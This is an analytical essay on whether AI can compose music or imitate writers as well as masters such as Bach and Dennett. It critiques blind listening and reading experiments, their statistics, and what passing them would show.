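Some sceptics think they can reject AI music without hearing it or consulting anyone who has. The philosopher and clarinettist Torbjörn Tännsjö (2026), in *Kan AI komponera bra musik?* (Can AI compose good music?), an essay published in August, asks whether AI composers can measure up to the geniuses of musical history. He reconstructs the reasoning of people who deny that AI can compose good instrumental music:

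1. All good music expresses feelings, attitudes or beliefs.
2. Only someone who has feelings, attitudes or beliefs can create music that expresses them.
3. AI has no feelings, attitudes or beliefs.
4. Therefore AI cannot produce good music.

Tännsjö accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but objects to the second premise. He distinguishes what a person means by an utterance from what the utterance itself means. For example, a tourist in Italy who wants cold water might ask for "aqua calda". *Calda* means hot, so the utterance is a request for hot water, although the tourist means to ask for cold.

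If music works in a similar way, a slow lament can express grief whether or not its composer felt any. Composers seem to do this regularly when they write funeral music for strangers. The sceptics' argument may be appealing because "express" has two senses, but the argument works only if both premises are true in the same sense. The premise that good music expresses feelings is plausible if "express" means sounding sad or joyful, while the premise that only a being with feelings can express them is plausible if it means revealing one's own feelings.

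If the argument worked, knowing that an AI wrote a chorale would be enough to reject the claim that it is superior, and blind preference tests would be irrelevant. Tännsjö's objection removes this reason for rejecting the claim, but it is not evidence that any particular AI composition is good.

### Whether there is anything to verify

A more radical view is that nobody can verify artistic superiority because there is no fact about which work is better. Hume sets out the case for this view before arguing against it. The argument is that a feeling, unlike an opinion, isn't about anything beyond itself and so can't be wrong. A thousand people could therefore have different feelings about the same object and all be right, and looking for real beauty would be as pointless as looking for real sweetness or bitterness.

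If artistic value depends on the audience in this way, the sceptical argument loses its force, because nobody needs special ability to know what they like. But the claim of superiority also becomes much weaker, because "better than Bach" would mean only that certain people preferred the new piece, which a blind preference test could fully measure.

Hume replies that nobody believes this when the difference is large. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby equal to John Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. This reply relies heavily on the confidence of people who share his taste. Hume was equally sure that the essayist Joseph Addison was far superior to John Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*, but many critics today would reverse that ranking.

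A better reply is that value does depend on an audience's response, but the first response doesn't settle it. Hume notes that a first reading is hurried and confused, and that some showy beauties please at first but soon become tiresome. Suppose a listener prefers a flashy chorale to a plain one, then learns to hear the inner voices and changes her mind. She will probably regard her earlier preference as a mistake, because she had missed most of what was there. So there can be a fact about what people would prefer after hearing a piece properly, and an audience can be wrong about it today. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued similarly that people who see no difference between a painting and a perfect fake may later learn to see one.

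This fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of Hume, in which judgments of beauty come from feeling and are neither true nor false, but some are still better than others. In *Kant on the Cognitive Significance of Beauty and Genius*, Kinnaman goes further on Kant's behalf and treats taste as a form of awareness of reality that people can reasonably ask others to justify.

The reply also suggests an experiment in which researchers teach one group of listeners to follow a model's chorales closely and another to follow Bach's, then test both groups' preferences blind. If each group simply preferred the music it had studied, familiarity would probably explain the preference. If both groups moved towards the model's chorales, that would be better evidence of merits that untrained listeners had missed, provided the teachers hadn't passed on their own preferences.

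Some disagreements might remain however well the judges are trained. Hume thought that a reader might favour Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and that nobody could call any of these preferences wrong. If well-trained listeners were similarly divided by age or temperament over a model's chorale and one of Bach's, there might be no further fact about which was better.

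## Experiments in which experts try to tell the machine from the master

People may never agree on whether a new chorale is better than Bach's, but who wrote it is a matter of fact. When experts can't tell who wrote it, how much that supports a claim of resemblance depends on details of the test that headlines usually leave out.

### From a concert hall to the internet

The composer David Cope wrote a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI). According to the University of California Academic Senate's *David Cope*, the program analysed existing music and recombined a composer's "signatures" (characteristic themes and turns of style). A computer-controlled piano performed the pieces on EMI's album *Bach by Design*. In the Computer History Museum's *Algorithmic Music*, Cope recalls being annoyed that the first reviewers complained mainly about the stiff playing.

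A concert at the University of Oregon in October 1997 removed that clue. The pianist Winifred Kerner played one piece by Bach, one by EMI and one by her husband, Steven Larson, who taught music theory there. Johnson (1997), in *Music by the numbers*, reported that the audience took Larson's piece for the computer's and EMI's for Bach's. If the audience used each label once, it got all three composers wrong, which would happen one time in three if the labels were assigned at random. The size of the audience adds little evidence, because everyone heard the same three pieces. But the concert included a human imitator, which many later tests lack, and the listeners thought he sounded less like Bach than the program did.

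Douglas Hofstadter, who organised the test, had once called it grotesque to imagine a cheap music box producing what Chopin or Bach might have written had they lived longer. In *Sounds Like Bach*, he admits he no longer quite knows what to think.

Later researchers trained neural networks on Bach's chorales and tested them online. Liang, Gotham and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic stylistic composition of Bach chorales with deep LSTM*, tested a model called BachBot on 2,336 people, whose answers were only 1% better than random guessing. *Quantifying Musical Style* (2020) describes a larger dataset from the same experiment, with 5,967 participants, including 511 experts. However, there were only 36 machine-made samples, so the results are much stronger evidence about those samples than about BachBot in general.

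### DeepBach

In *DeepBach*, Hadjeres, Pachet and Nielsen (2017) kept the melodies of 50 Bach chorales and had their model write the three lower voices. They cut two 12-second extracts from each chorale. Listeners heard one extract at a time, by Bach, DeepBach or one of two simpler models, and voted "Bach" or "Computer". Of the 1,272 participants, 261 seldom listened to classical music, 646 called themselves music lovers or musicians, and 365 were composition students or professional musicians.

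Listeners voted "Bach" for about half of DeepBach's extracts. This would mean they were guessing only if they also voted "Bach" for about half of Bach's own extracts. Suppose they voted "Bach" for 75% of the genuine extracts and 50% of DeepBach's. With equal numbers of each, they would be right 62.5% of the time. Hadjeres and colleagues report that listeners with more expertise were better at telling the computer from Bach, but they show this only in a bar chart without percentages, so it is hard to say how much better.

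DeepBach chose each note by considering only the four beats on either side. Listeners heard twelve-second extracts, about a fifth of a typical chorale, so they had little chance to notice whether the music had any longer plan. Hadjeres and colleagues argue that chorales have no clear long-term dependencies anyway. That may be right, but a similar test of a fugue would miss much of its long-term structure.

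### JS Fake Chorales

*JS Fake Chorales* (Peracha, 2021) used complete pieces instead of extracts. Peracha's model generated 500 chorales in a row, from scratch, and the test included all of them. Listeners first heard a genuine Bach chorale, which they could replay at any time. They then judged whether another piece was by Bach or the machine, and learned the right answer after each round. The experiment collected 6,810 responses from about 446 people.

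These listeners correctly identified 57.3% of the machine pieces and 47.6% of the Bach pieces. Peracha's headline figure, that people were 7.3% better than a coin flip, covers only the machine pieces. Overall, the listeners gave 3,635 correct answers, about 53% of the total. Answering "machine" every time would have scored higher, because 59% of the pieces they heard were the machine's.

A fairer measure is the average of the two rates, which comes to 50% for anyone who ignores the music, whichever answer they favour:

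| Musical education, as reported by the listener | Responses | Bach pieces identified | Machine pieces identified | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,786 | 48.1% | 58.6% | 53.3% |
| Some, without a qualification | 2,294 | 47.2% | 55.4% | 51.3% |
| School qualification | 1,247 | 52.4% | 55.9% | 54.2% |
| Undergraduate degree | 630 | 37.1% | 61.5% | 49.3% |
| Postgraduate degree | 563 | 45.1% | 64.1% | 54.6% |
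| Postgraduate degree specialising in Bach | 290 | 54.2% | 48.8% | 51.5% |
| Everyone | 6,810 | 47.6% | 57.3% | 52.5% |

The self-declared Bach specialists did slightly worse than people with no musical education. The DeepBach results suggest that knowing Bach does help, and Peracha suspects that the labels here were unreliable. Participants chose their own level of education from a menu, and nobody checked it. At the average of about 15 responses per person, there would have been only about 19 self-declared specialists.

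About two-thirds of the participants were online workers, who had to give ten correct answers within 30 minutes to be paid. Peracha hoped this would discourage guessing, since a wrong answer meant listening to another whole piece. But the median machine piece lasted only about 23 seconds at the fixed tempo, and a worker who guessed every time could expect to reach ten correct answers after about 20 pieces, well within the time limit.

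Peracha also tested whether each group credited Bach's pieces to Bach more often than the machine's. The *p-value* in such a test is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if listeners really treated both kinds of piece alike. Peracha concluded that no group showed a difference, because none of the p-values was below 0.001. At the more usual threshold of 0.05, three of the six groups did. A strict threshold protects researchers from announcing a difference that isn't there. When the attractive conclusion is that there is no difference, strictness makes it easier to reach. For all the responses together, the p-value was about 0.00006, and Peracha accepts that listeners could tell the two apart to some extent. (The calculation treats responses as independent, although most people gave several.)

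### The Dennett experiment

In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) tested whether judges could tell the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answers from a machine's. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. Dennett then answered ten questions about subjects such as consciousness, free will and God, in 40 to 122 words each. The researchers put the same questions to the model and kept four answers to each, without selecting for quality. For each question, judges saw all five answers in random order and had to pick Dennett's, so the chance rate was 20%.

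Dennett and one of the researchers nominated 25 experts, most of whom had read over a thousand pages of his work. The researchers predicted that these experts would be right at least 80% of the time, but they were right 51% of the time. Readers of a philosophy blog, many with doctorates in philosophy, were right 48% of the time. Another 98 people, recruited online, had a task that sounds easier, which was to pick the answer written by a human philosopher. Most of them had never heard of Dennett, and they were right 24% of the time, which is statistically compatible with guessing.

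A score of 51% is much better with five options than with two, because guessing alone would score 20% rather than 50%. Suppose an expert sometimes recognises Dennett's answer and otherwise guesses among all five. To score 51%, the expert must recognise the answer about 39% of the time and guess correctly another 12% of the time. If the choice were between Dennett's answer and one machine answer, the same expert would score about 69%. On this rough comparison, the Dennett experts did far better than Peracha's listeners.

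Some of the experts were probably better than the 51% average. Their scores out of 10 had a standard deviation of 2.16, whereas luck alone would have produced about 1.58 if every expert had had a 51% chance on every question. The difference implies that the experts' true accuracies varied by roughly 15 percentage points around the average. An expert that far above average would pick out Dennett about two-thirds of the time. A claim that experts can't recognise the master could therefore be false of the best experts even if it is roughly true of the average one.

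The experts did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80% and 76% correct. Dennett had called them "Dave" and "Jerry", which the model never did, and some participants noticed. On the other eight questions, the experts averaged 44%.

### When the imitation looks more typical

One question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett answered that today's smart machines don't have beliefs because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Only 5 of the 25 experts chose this answer. Eleven chose a machine answer that some existing robots already have beliefs, with a reference to the work of roboticist Rodney Brooks. Eight chose a different machine answer.

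The experts chose the imitation because Dennett's early work seemed to encourage a generous attitude to machine beliefs, and his real answer appeared to conflict with it. He later told the researchers he wished he had added a sentence saying that he does insist chess computers are very limited agents, whose behaviour we can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Knowing his philosophy well helped to mislead the experts, because they were looking for the answer that best matched his published views, and the imitation matched them better than his short joke did.

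Something similar happened when the researchers asked about free will. Eleven experts chose a machine answer that began by distinguishing types of freedom, a standard move for philosophers with Dennett's position. Eight chose Dennett's own answer, in which he told the questioners that asking the question showed they had free will.

A model has an advantage in such a contest because it learns what an author usually writes, whereas the author can write something unusual. The model's answers contained 124 different five-word strings that also appear in Dennett's works, or about 38 per thousand words, compared with 18, or about 24 per thousand, in Dennett's own answers. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the model may be a "supernormal" Dennett, more likely to use his favourite phrases than he was. They ran it at a temperature of 0.7, which would have strengthened this tendency. EMI, which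 reassembled Bach's signatures, may have had the same advantage over Larson.

### What a tie can rule out

In *Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias*, Seo (2026) played 53 listeners a passage from a Beethoven piano sonata and a passage by a model trained on the sonatas, then asked which one a human had composed. Among the 20 listeners with at least 11 years of musical training, 9 chose Beethoven's passage, 9 chose the model's and 2 were unsure. Of all the listeners, 30 chose the model's passage and 21 chose Beethoven's. Seo concludes that even experts can't distinguish the model's music from Beethoven's.

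Nine correct answers out of 18 is the chance rate, but judges with quite different abilities could easily get the same score. The *95% confidence interval*, which is the range of true accuracies that the result does not rule out by the usual standard, runs from about 26% to about 74%. If these experts had a true accuracy of 60%, a test with 18 answers would detect it less than one time in ten.

More answers narrow the interval. When judges score about 50%, the margin of error on either side is roughly:

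margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), or about 1 / √n

Here n is the number of independent answers. Excluding a true accuracy of 60% requires a margin of at most 10 percentage points, which takes about 100 answers. Excluding 55% takes about 400, and excluding 52% takes about 2,500. These figures assume that the judges score exactly 50%. Judges who are only guessing will often score slightly higher by luck, so researchers who want an 80% chance of excluding 60% need about 200 answers.

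Researchers can't prove that judges have no ability, however many answers they collect, but they can decide beforehand how small an ability would be negligible and collect enough answers to exclude anything larger. Seo instead tested whether the listeners' combined score differed from 50%, obtained a p-value of 0.26, and took this as confirmation that the model had succeeded. By that reasoning, a researcher could make any imitation look convincing by recruiting fewer listeners, because a smaller sample is less likely to reveal a real ability.

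Even a hundred experts would not have been enough here, because they would all have heard the same two passages, and some of a model's pieces are more convincing than others. If the share of listeners fooled varies from piece to piece with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a test of one randomly chosen piece leaves an uncertainty of at least 15 points about the model's typical piece, however many people listen. The uncertainty from this source falls to 2.5 points with 36 pieces, as in the BachBot data, and to less than 1 point with Peracha's 500.

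### The wider evidence

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. Seventeen cast doubt on whether people could do better than chance, six found that they could, and the other seven did not clearly support either view. Ramos concludes that people are generally unreliable at this task.

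The results of the two opposing groups of studies overlap, though. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 67% in the doubtful studies and from 61% to 100% in the positive ones. The 67% came from a study with 6 judges, and the 61% from one with 250.

Ramos's calculations also use the number of judges as the sample size, even where each judge assessed many items. This makes small panels of experts look uninformative. In one study, two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, scores that are possible only if each judged dozens of statements. Under Ramos's method, even two judges with perfect scores would have a confidence interval reaching down to 34%. Most of the studies concern ordinary material with no master's style to match, such as restaurant reviews, student essays and radiology reports, so they are only indirect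 evidence about Bach or Dennett.

In the study with 28% accuracy, university language instructors tried to identify machine translations and were wrong far more often than right. People can't be consistently wrong about two things that seem the same to them, so the instructors must have noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, as the experts apparently did with Dennett's robot answer. Researchers could test the ability to notice a difference separately by presenting three works, two of them from the same source, and asking for the odd one out. A listener could then succeed without knowing which composer was human.

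The way songs are paired also affects the results. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), listeners did no better than guessing when the researchers paired human and AI songs at random, but they could tell which was which when the two songs were very similar. Perhaps differences in genre and mood in the random pairs distracted them from more useful clues. If so, Seo's listeners might have done better with two closely matched passages.

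Judges also do better if they know what to look for. Ramos describes an experiment in which people talked with a partner that might be an AI. Those warned of this identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for the others.

### Selection, length and superficial clues

Seo chose the machine's passage to show the model at its best. Suppose only one in ten of a model's pieces could fool an expert. A researcher who generates 20 pieces still has about an 88% chance of getting at least one that could. If the researcher can recognise that piece and uses it in the test, the model will probably pass, even though nine-tenths of its output would fail.

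Selecting the best outputs is misleading if the claim is about what a model usually produces, but not if it is about one particular piece, since human composers discard drafts too. Dennett suggested that an artist might reasonably generate many outputs, edit the best and present them as original work. The credit would then belong partly to the person who chose them.

Even careful experiments involve some filtering. Peracha restricted the model to pieces with four beats in a bar because listeners seemed more likely to identify those in other metres. Schwitzgebel and colleagues discarded answers that were too short, and for one question they needed 22 attempts to get four usable answers. They also excluded one answer that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have been offensive. These rules are much milder than picking the best answer, but they still removed some of the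 model's failures.

Short works favour the machine because they give the listener fewer clues to combine. Suppose a listener judges a single extract correctly 60% of the time. If she heard five extracts from the same source and went with the majority of her verdicts, she would be right about 68% of the time. With 25 extracts, she would be right about 85% of the time. This assumes that her mistakes are independent and ignores anything she might learn from the structure of a whole piece. The programs that identified chess players by their style used 100 games at a time.

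Conversation would give judges a further advantage. Schwitzgebel and colleagues stress that their experiment was not a Turing test, in which the judge can question the machine at length. They expected that the experts would reliably recognise the real Dennett in a Turing test. GPT-3 had a short memory and often lost track of the conversation. Current models are much better in both respects, so the prediction may no longer hold.

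Researchers usually try to remove clues that have nothing to do with style. Schwitzgebel and colleagues standardised the quotation marks and dashes, and Peracha played every piece on the same synthesised piano. Otherwise, a listener might judge the sound instead of the composition. Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025) warn in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* that inexperienced listeners can easily confuse artistic quality with recording quality.

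But it isn't always obvious which clues are superficial. Calling Jerry Fodor "Jerry" has little to do with Dennett's philosophy, but it is how he chose to write about someone he knew. Seo converted Beethoven's passage into the model's own note format and had software play it at a fixed speed. This made the comparison fair to the machine, but it may have removed some of what makes Beethoven recognisable.

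### What a pass means for each claim

When a machine passes such a test, the result supports a claim of resemblance only for judges and conditions like those in the test. Other judges, including programs, may still see a difference. *Bach or Mock?* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a grading function that separated Bach's chorales from a model's better than human experts did. Software can also do worse than people. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models* (Strasser, 2023) reports that the first version of the AI-text detector GPTZero rated all 40 of the machine's Dennett answers as human.

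Passing a test on single works also doesn't show that a model resembles the master across a whole body of work. A program that wrote the same excellent chorale every time could fool each listener who heard it once. Lerch and colleagues treat the variety of a system's output as something to measure separately.

The Dennett experiment is unusually useful for testing claims about what a master would have written, because Dennett answered the same questions himself. On robots, the experts favoured an answer in which some machines already have beliefs, but Dennett had written that they don't. The experts' choice of the most Dennett-like answer was therefore poor evidence that he would have given it. His later comment was somewhat closer to the machine's answer, so the model may have captured a view he held but didn't express at the time.

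The claim that Dennett *could* have written an answer is sometimes very easy to support. One expert chose as Dennett's a machine answer about free will that says his book *Freedom Evolves* will appear next year. The book came out in 2003, so he could have written that sentence in 2002 but not in 2022, when the experiment took place.

Passing such a test is weakest as evidence that the machine has surpassed the master. Schwitzgebel and colleagues treat the experts' difficulty in telling the answers apart as a sign of high quality, which is reasonable up to a point. If judges can't tell two sets of works apart, the machine's are probably not much worse in any way those judges would notice. But the test compares the machine's works only with the master's works it includes, which may be far from the master's best. Dennett's answers were a few lines written for an experiment. Seo chose a Beethoven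 passage that listeners were unlikely to know, because recognising it would have given away the answer. Most researchers have to avoid famous works for the same reason, so their tests leave out much of what made the master famous.

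## Experiments in which readers choose between machine and human imitations

In a study released in 2025 and revised in 2026, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked readers whether they preferred a language model's or a trained writer's imitation of a famous author, not which imitation a machine had written. Readers' preference reversed when the researchers changed how the models learned each author's style.

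### The contest

The researchers chose 50 authors, including Virginia Woolf, Ernest Hemingway, Han Kang and Sally Rooney. Twenty-eight writers from American creative writing programmes such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop wrote the human imitations. They picked the authors they wanted to imitate, and three writers imitated each author, which produced 150 passages of up to 450 words. They earned $75 a passage and had no deadline.

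Every competitor worked from a description of a real passage. The description for Ottessa Moshfegh has a narrator who buys a television and video recorder on 11 September 2001, loses a friend in the attacks, and keeps replaying footage of a woman leaping from the North Tower. The competitors had to turn this into 250 words in Moshfegh's style. Moshfegh had already supplied the events and the central image, so the contest was mostly about phrasing.

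In the first round, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same written instructions as the human writers. All three models are now several generations old. In the second round, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. Each copy wrote one passage, which readers judged against the three human passages for that author. GPT-4o's earlier training data might have included the original books, so the researchers checked that the copies' passages shared little wording with them.

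Judges compared one human and one machine passage without knowing the sources. Some chose the passage they thought was better written. Others also saw the author's original and chose the passage they thought was closer to its style. Three of the trained writers judged each pair, along with about 20 general readers from a pool of 516 college-educated people in Britain and the United States. The two rounds produced 10,920 judgments.

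### The reversal

The table gives the odds ratios, with the approximate share of choices that went to the AI in brackets.

| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

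The trained writers clearly preferred human work to the prompted models' work, but preferred the fine-tuned models' work to human work. General readers already favoured the prompted models on quality, and fine-tuning increased their preference. For the same authors, fine-tuning raised the AI's share of choices by a median of 34 percentage points on style and 13 on quality, so the smaller set of authors in the second round does not explain the reversal.

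The trained writers' preference on quality is the least certain of the four results for fine-tuning. Its 95% confidence interval is an odds ratio of 1.16 to 3.02, or about 52% to 63% of choices. The interval accounts for each reader judging several pairs, but not for many judgments being about the same machine passage. There were only 30 fine-tuned passages, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

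On the quality of the fine-tuned passages, the trained writers had a kappa of 0.67, which means that two of them would agree on about 84% of pairs. Agreement that high suggests that the 58% share did not come from a series of near-ties. The writers must often have agreed that the machine's passage was better, and often that the human's was. A publisher who used such a model would get some passages that were better than a human's and some that were worse, and would still need someone to tell which were which.

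The trained writers' other kappas ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, while the general readers' ranged from 0.08 to 0.26. General readers could agree this little and still strongly prefer the AI overall. If every reader picked the AI at random 70% of the time, two readers would agree on 58% of pairs. At that same rate of preference, the general readers' kappa of 0.12 for the quality of fine-tuned passages corresponds to agreement on only about 63%. They leaned towards the AI almost everywhere but agreed little on where it had done especially well.

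Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned models beat the human imitators on style for 29 of the 30 authors and on quality for 28. These counts combine votes from both groups of judges, and general readers cast seven-eighths of them. Each author's result depends on a single machine passage, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would usually imitate that author.

The amount of text available for fine-tuning made almost no difference to the results. This counts against Dhillon's suggestion, in the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), that the model struggled to capture Tony Tulathimutte's style because he had published too few books for it to learn from. Dhillon also suggests, more plausibly, that Tulathimutte's transgressive humour, internet slang and abrupt changes of tone are hard to copy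 without making them bland.

### Clichés and detectability

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that trained writers preferred the fine-tuned passages because fine-tuning removed features that mark a text as AI writing, such as a high density of clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. In the first round, trained writers were much less likely to choose passages with high Pangram scores, but general readers didn't penalise such passages.

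The correlation between Pangram scores and trained writers' preferences can't show that they disliked the features Pangram detects. It mostly repeats the finding that they preferred the human passages, because Pangram separated human from prompted AI text almost perfectly, which made its score close to a second label for the source. Among trained writers, going from the lowest Pangram score to the highest divided a passage's odds of winning on style by 6.3, while being AI-written divided them by about 6.25 (an odds ratio of 0.16). The figures for general readers on quality also match, at 1.82 in both analyses.

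The analysis of clichés is more specific but leaves most of the effect unexplained. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the trained writers' preferences, and three measured features together accounted for about 25%. After fine-tuning, the share for clichés fell to 1.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Dhillon describes other faults that bothered these readers, including over-explained emotions and a smoothness that "did not feel earned". In a more direct test, an editor would remove only the clichés from the prompted passages, and new judges would read both versions.

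### The missing comparison

Neither round included the author's own passage. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) explain in a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, that judges could have found the original online, or might have read it before and chosen it for that reason. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the published study did not test whether the AI imitations were better than the author's own writing. Lit Hub's page for a podcast about this research, *Vauhini Vara and Karan Mahajan on When AI Tries to Sound Like*, nevertheless says that creative writing students preferred AI imitations "to the writers themselves".

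The results are compatible with the model usually losing to the author, but also with it narrowly winning. The fine-tuned model beats the students with odds of about 1.4 to 1. If readers would choose the author's page over a student's imitation 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), then on the simple assumption that each competitor has a fixed strength, the author would beat the model with odds of about 6.5 to 1, or 87% of the time. If the author would beat the students only 55% of the time, the model would narrowly beat the author by the same calculation. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because the researchers didn't measure how the students compared with the authors.

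A few less careful contests have included the work of established writers. For a *New York Times* quiz in March 2026, an AI chose passages of strong writing and wrote its own versions. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI's writing. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post about the quiz, mentions only five choices, so the result is precise but covers very few passages. The blogger complains that the human samples, which the model Claude had selected, were not all especially good, and that any reader of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of them. A critical post, *hot take problems with ai prose*, identifies one of the writers as Cormac McCarthy and calls his sentence about men and stone perhaps the strongest in the quiz.

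Another contest used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one trivial story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 of these versions in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in the same styles. Readers who didn't know the sources chose GPT-4's version as the better match for the named style 55.3% of the time. However, GPT-4 was competing with a master's work in translation, and readers judged only how well each text fitted a label such as "Cockney" or "Science Fiction". Queneau's science fiction is full of invented alien words, while GPT-4 mostly moved the bus into space. Readers who want a recognisable example of a genre may prefer GPT-4's approach without thinking it better writing.

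The largest margin comes from poetry. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalyse an experiment by Porter and Machery in which 230 people rated ten poems without knowing who wrote them. On a seven-point scale, poems by ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 5.30 for quality, against 4.18 for poems by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky. But the AI poems imitated five other poets, so the experiment never compared an imitation with work by the poet it imitated. Readers may also have marked Chaucer's poem down because they struggled with its English, which is over six hundred years old. This is decent evidence that ordinary readers often prefer AI writing to famous writing on a quick reading. It doesn't show what the same readers would prefer after studying both, or what experts would choose.

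A better test would use pages that no judge could have read. Authors with a book in press could lend the researchers the finished manuscript, and the researchers could draw passages from it at random. If the authors chose the passages, they would probably send their best, while abandoned drafts might contain their worst. The model and several human imitators would then write from descriptions of the randomly drawn passages, and the judges would compare each result with the author's page. The researchers would need to use every machine passage they generated and keep the manuscript away from any model until the test was over.

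As in the listening tests, adding passages would help more than adding readers. If the share of readers who prefer the machine has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between passages, the margin of error is about 9 points with 30 passages and 5 with 100. Some of the descriptions should be only a sentence long, because a full description gives the model the author's inventions, and a win would then show only that it could phrase them better. Even with short descriptions, beating random pages, which are mostly the author's ordinary work, would not show that the model could beat the author's best.

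### Why experts and general readers chose differently

The companion paper analyses the explanations that judges wrote for their choices. It uses the 28 trained writers and 131 general readers, and decides each pair by majority vote. With prompted models, the trained writers preferred the human passage on quality in 82.7% of pairs, but the general readers did so in 44%. With fine-tuned models, the trained writers preferred the AI passage in 62% of pairs and the general readers in 69%.

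General readers tended to reward writing that "flows well" or is easy to follow. One of them, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked, "Why are the sentences so unbearably long in Excerpt1?" That is a reasonable complaint about quality, but as a judgment of style it would fault the imitation for the very long sentences Wallace was famous for.

The trained writers wrote longer explanations than the general readers, averaging 126 words against 79, and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and whether the tone was convincing. Better pay may have helped, since the trained writers earned at least $7.50 per comparison and the general readers about $15 an hour. But the trained writers' explanations also agreed on details. Two of them compared imitations of Annie Ernaux in which a working-class girl eats in an expensive restaurant.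 Both disliked the version that explained her embarrassment and praised the other for having her remark that in those days she didn't know what yogurt was.

The groups could also reach the same verdict for different reasons, which a count of votes would not show. In one pair, the fine-tuned model, imitating Marilynne Robinson, described a missing woman's absence as "so full of longing it became a presence of its own". A trained writer chose this passage for the rhythm of its repeated clauses. A general reader chose it because it was coherent and very poetic, and called a sentence about the taste of a berry beautiful.

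Chakrabarty and Dhillon take the agreement among trained writers as a reason to use experts for such tasks. The agreement is good evidence that the writers were responding to something in the text, but it may also reflect a shared education. "Show, don't tell" was a slogan of American writing programmes in the 1940s, and the two judges of the Ernaux passages were in effect applying it. One of the writers compared AI's homogenising voice to the effect of these programmes, and another said that students arrive having read the same books. Judges from another literary tradition, such as French editors of Ernaux, would help show how much of the agreement depends on that education.

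The companion paper also suggests that fine-tuning makes AI writing indistinguishable from human writing, even to trained writers. The experiment didn't test this, because nobody had to say which passage was the machine's. The trained writers preferred the AI's style in 81% of the pairs, so they evidently noticed a difference.

### What the writers said afterwards

A few weeks after the judging, 21 of the 28 writers agreed to interviews of about an hour, in which they learned they had sometimes preferred AI text. One was "pretty horrified" and had expected to be better at recognising it. Another said that, line by line, the AI wrote competently, was sometimes funny and understood irony. A third writer began asking what in their own work a machine couldn't mimic.

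Several of the writers lost confidence in their judgment. One worried that they had been looking mainly for readability, and so might have chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. Another pointed out that readers often go by their first reaction when pieces are short and presented without context. Both points are useful criticisms of the experiment as well as of the judges. A third writer concluded that they would have to run all their students' work through AI checkers, but these would have been little help against the fine-tuned models, since Pangram missed 97% of the models' passages and GPTZero missed all of them.

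The examples the researchers chose for the interviews probably made the writers' reactions worse. Each writer received 15 pairs of passages in advance. In ten of them, a judge had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had preferred an AI passage to a colleague's. The researchers included no pairs in which the human passage had won, although the same group had strongly favoured human writing over the prompted models. A writer who saw only these pairs could easily conclude that their judgment was worse than it was. The interviews are good evidence of how experts react to such cases, but weak evidence of how much confidence the writers should have lost.

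The writers also may not have made a mistake. They were asked to pick the better passage, so if the AI's passage was better, choosing it was correct, and they had misjudged only what machines could do. One of them said that "you want to always be picking the person", which treats a preference for AI text as a failure to detect it.

Some writers responded by changing what they valued. One said that writing is a way of seeing and thinking, and that AI eliminates it. That may well be the best reason for a person to write, but it concerns the process, so it doesn't help a reader compare two finished pages. Others said that literature should produce new insights, which readers can at least look for in a text. Writers who adopt a new criterion after losing a blind test could write it down before the next one, so everyone can see whether it changes the result.

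### How beliefs about the author change the verdict

Haverals and Martin measured how much a label affects such choices. Their 556 participants each compared five pairs of Queneau's and GPT-4's texts, and the researchers divided them at random into three groups:

| What readers saw | Share choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|
| No information about the author | 55.3% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% |
| Swapped labels, with GPT-4's text credited to Queneau | 61.5% |

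Swapping the labels raised the AI's share by 13.7 percentage points, so at least about one choice in seven depended on the label. AI models that judged the same texts shifted by 34.3 points. Readers who saw labels decided in about 90 seconds, compared with 116 for those who didn't, which suggests that some used the label as a shortcut.

Part of this effect may come from readers deferring to Queneau's reputation, since the human label named him and his translator. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a similar effect, but only with AI models as judges.

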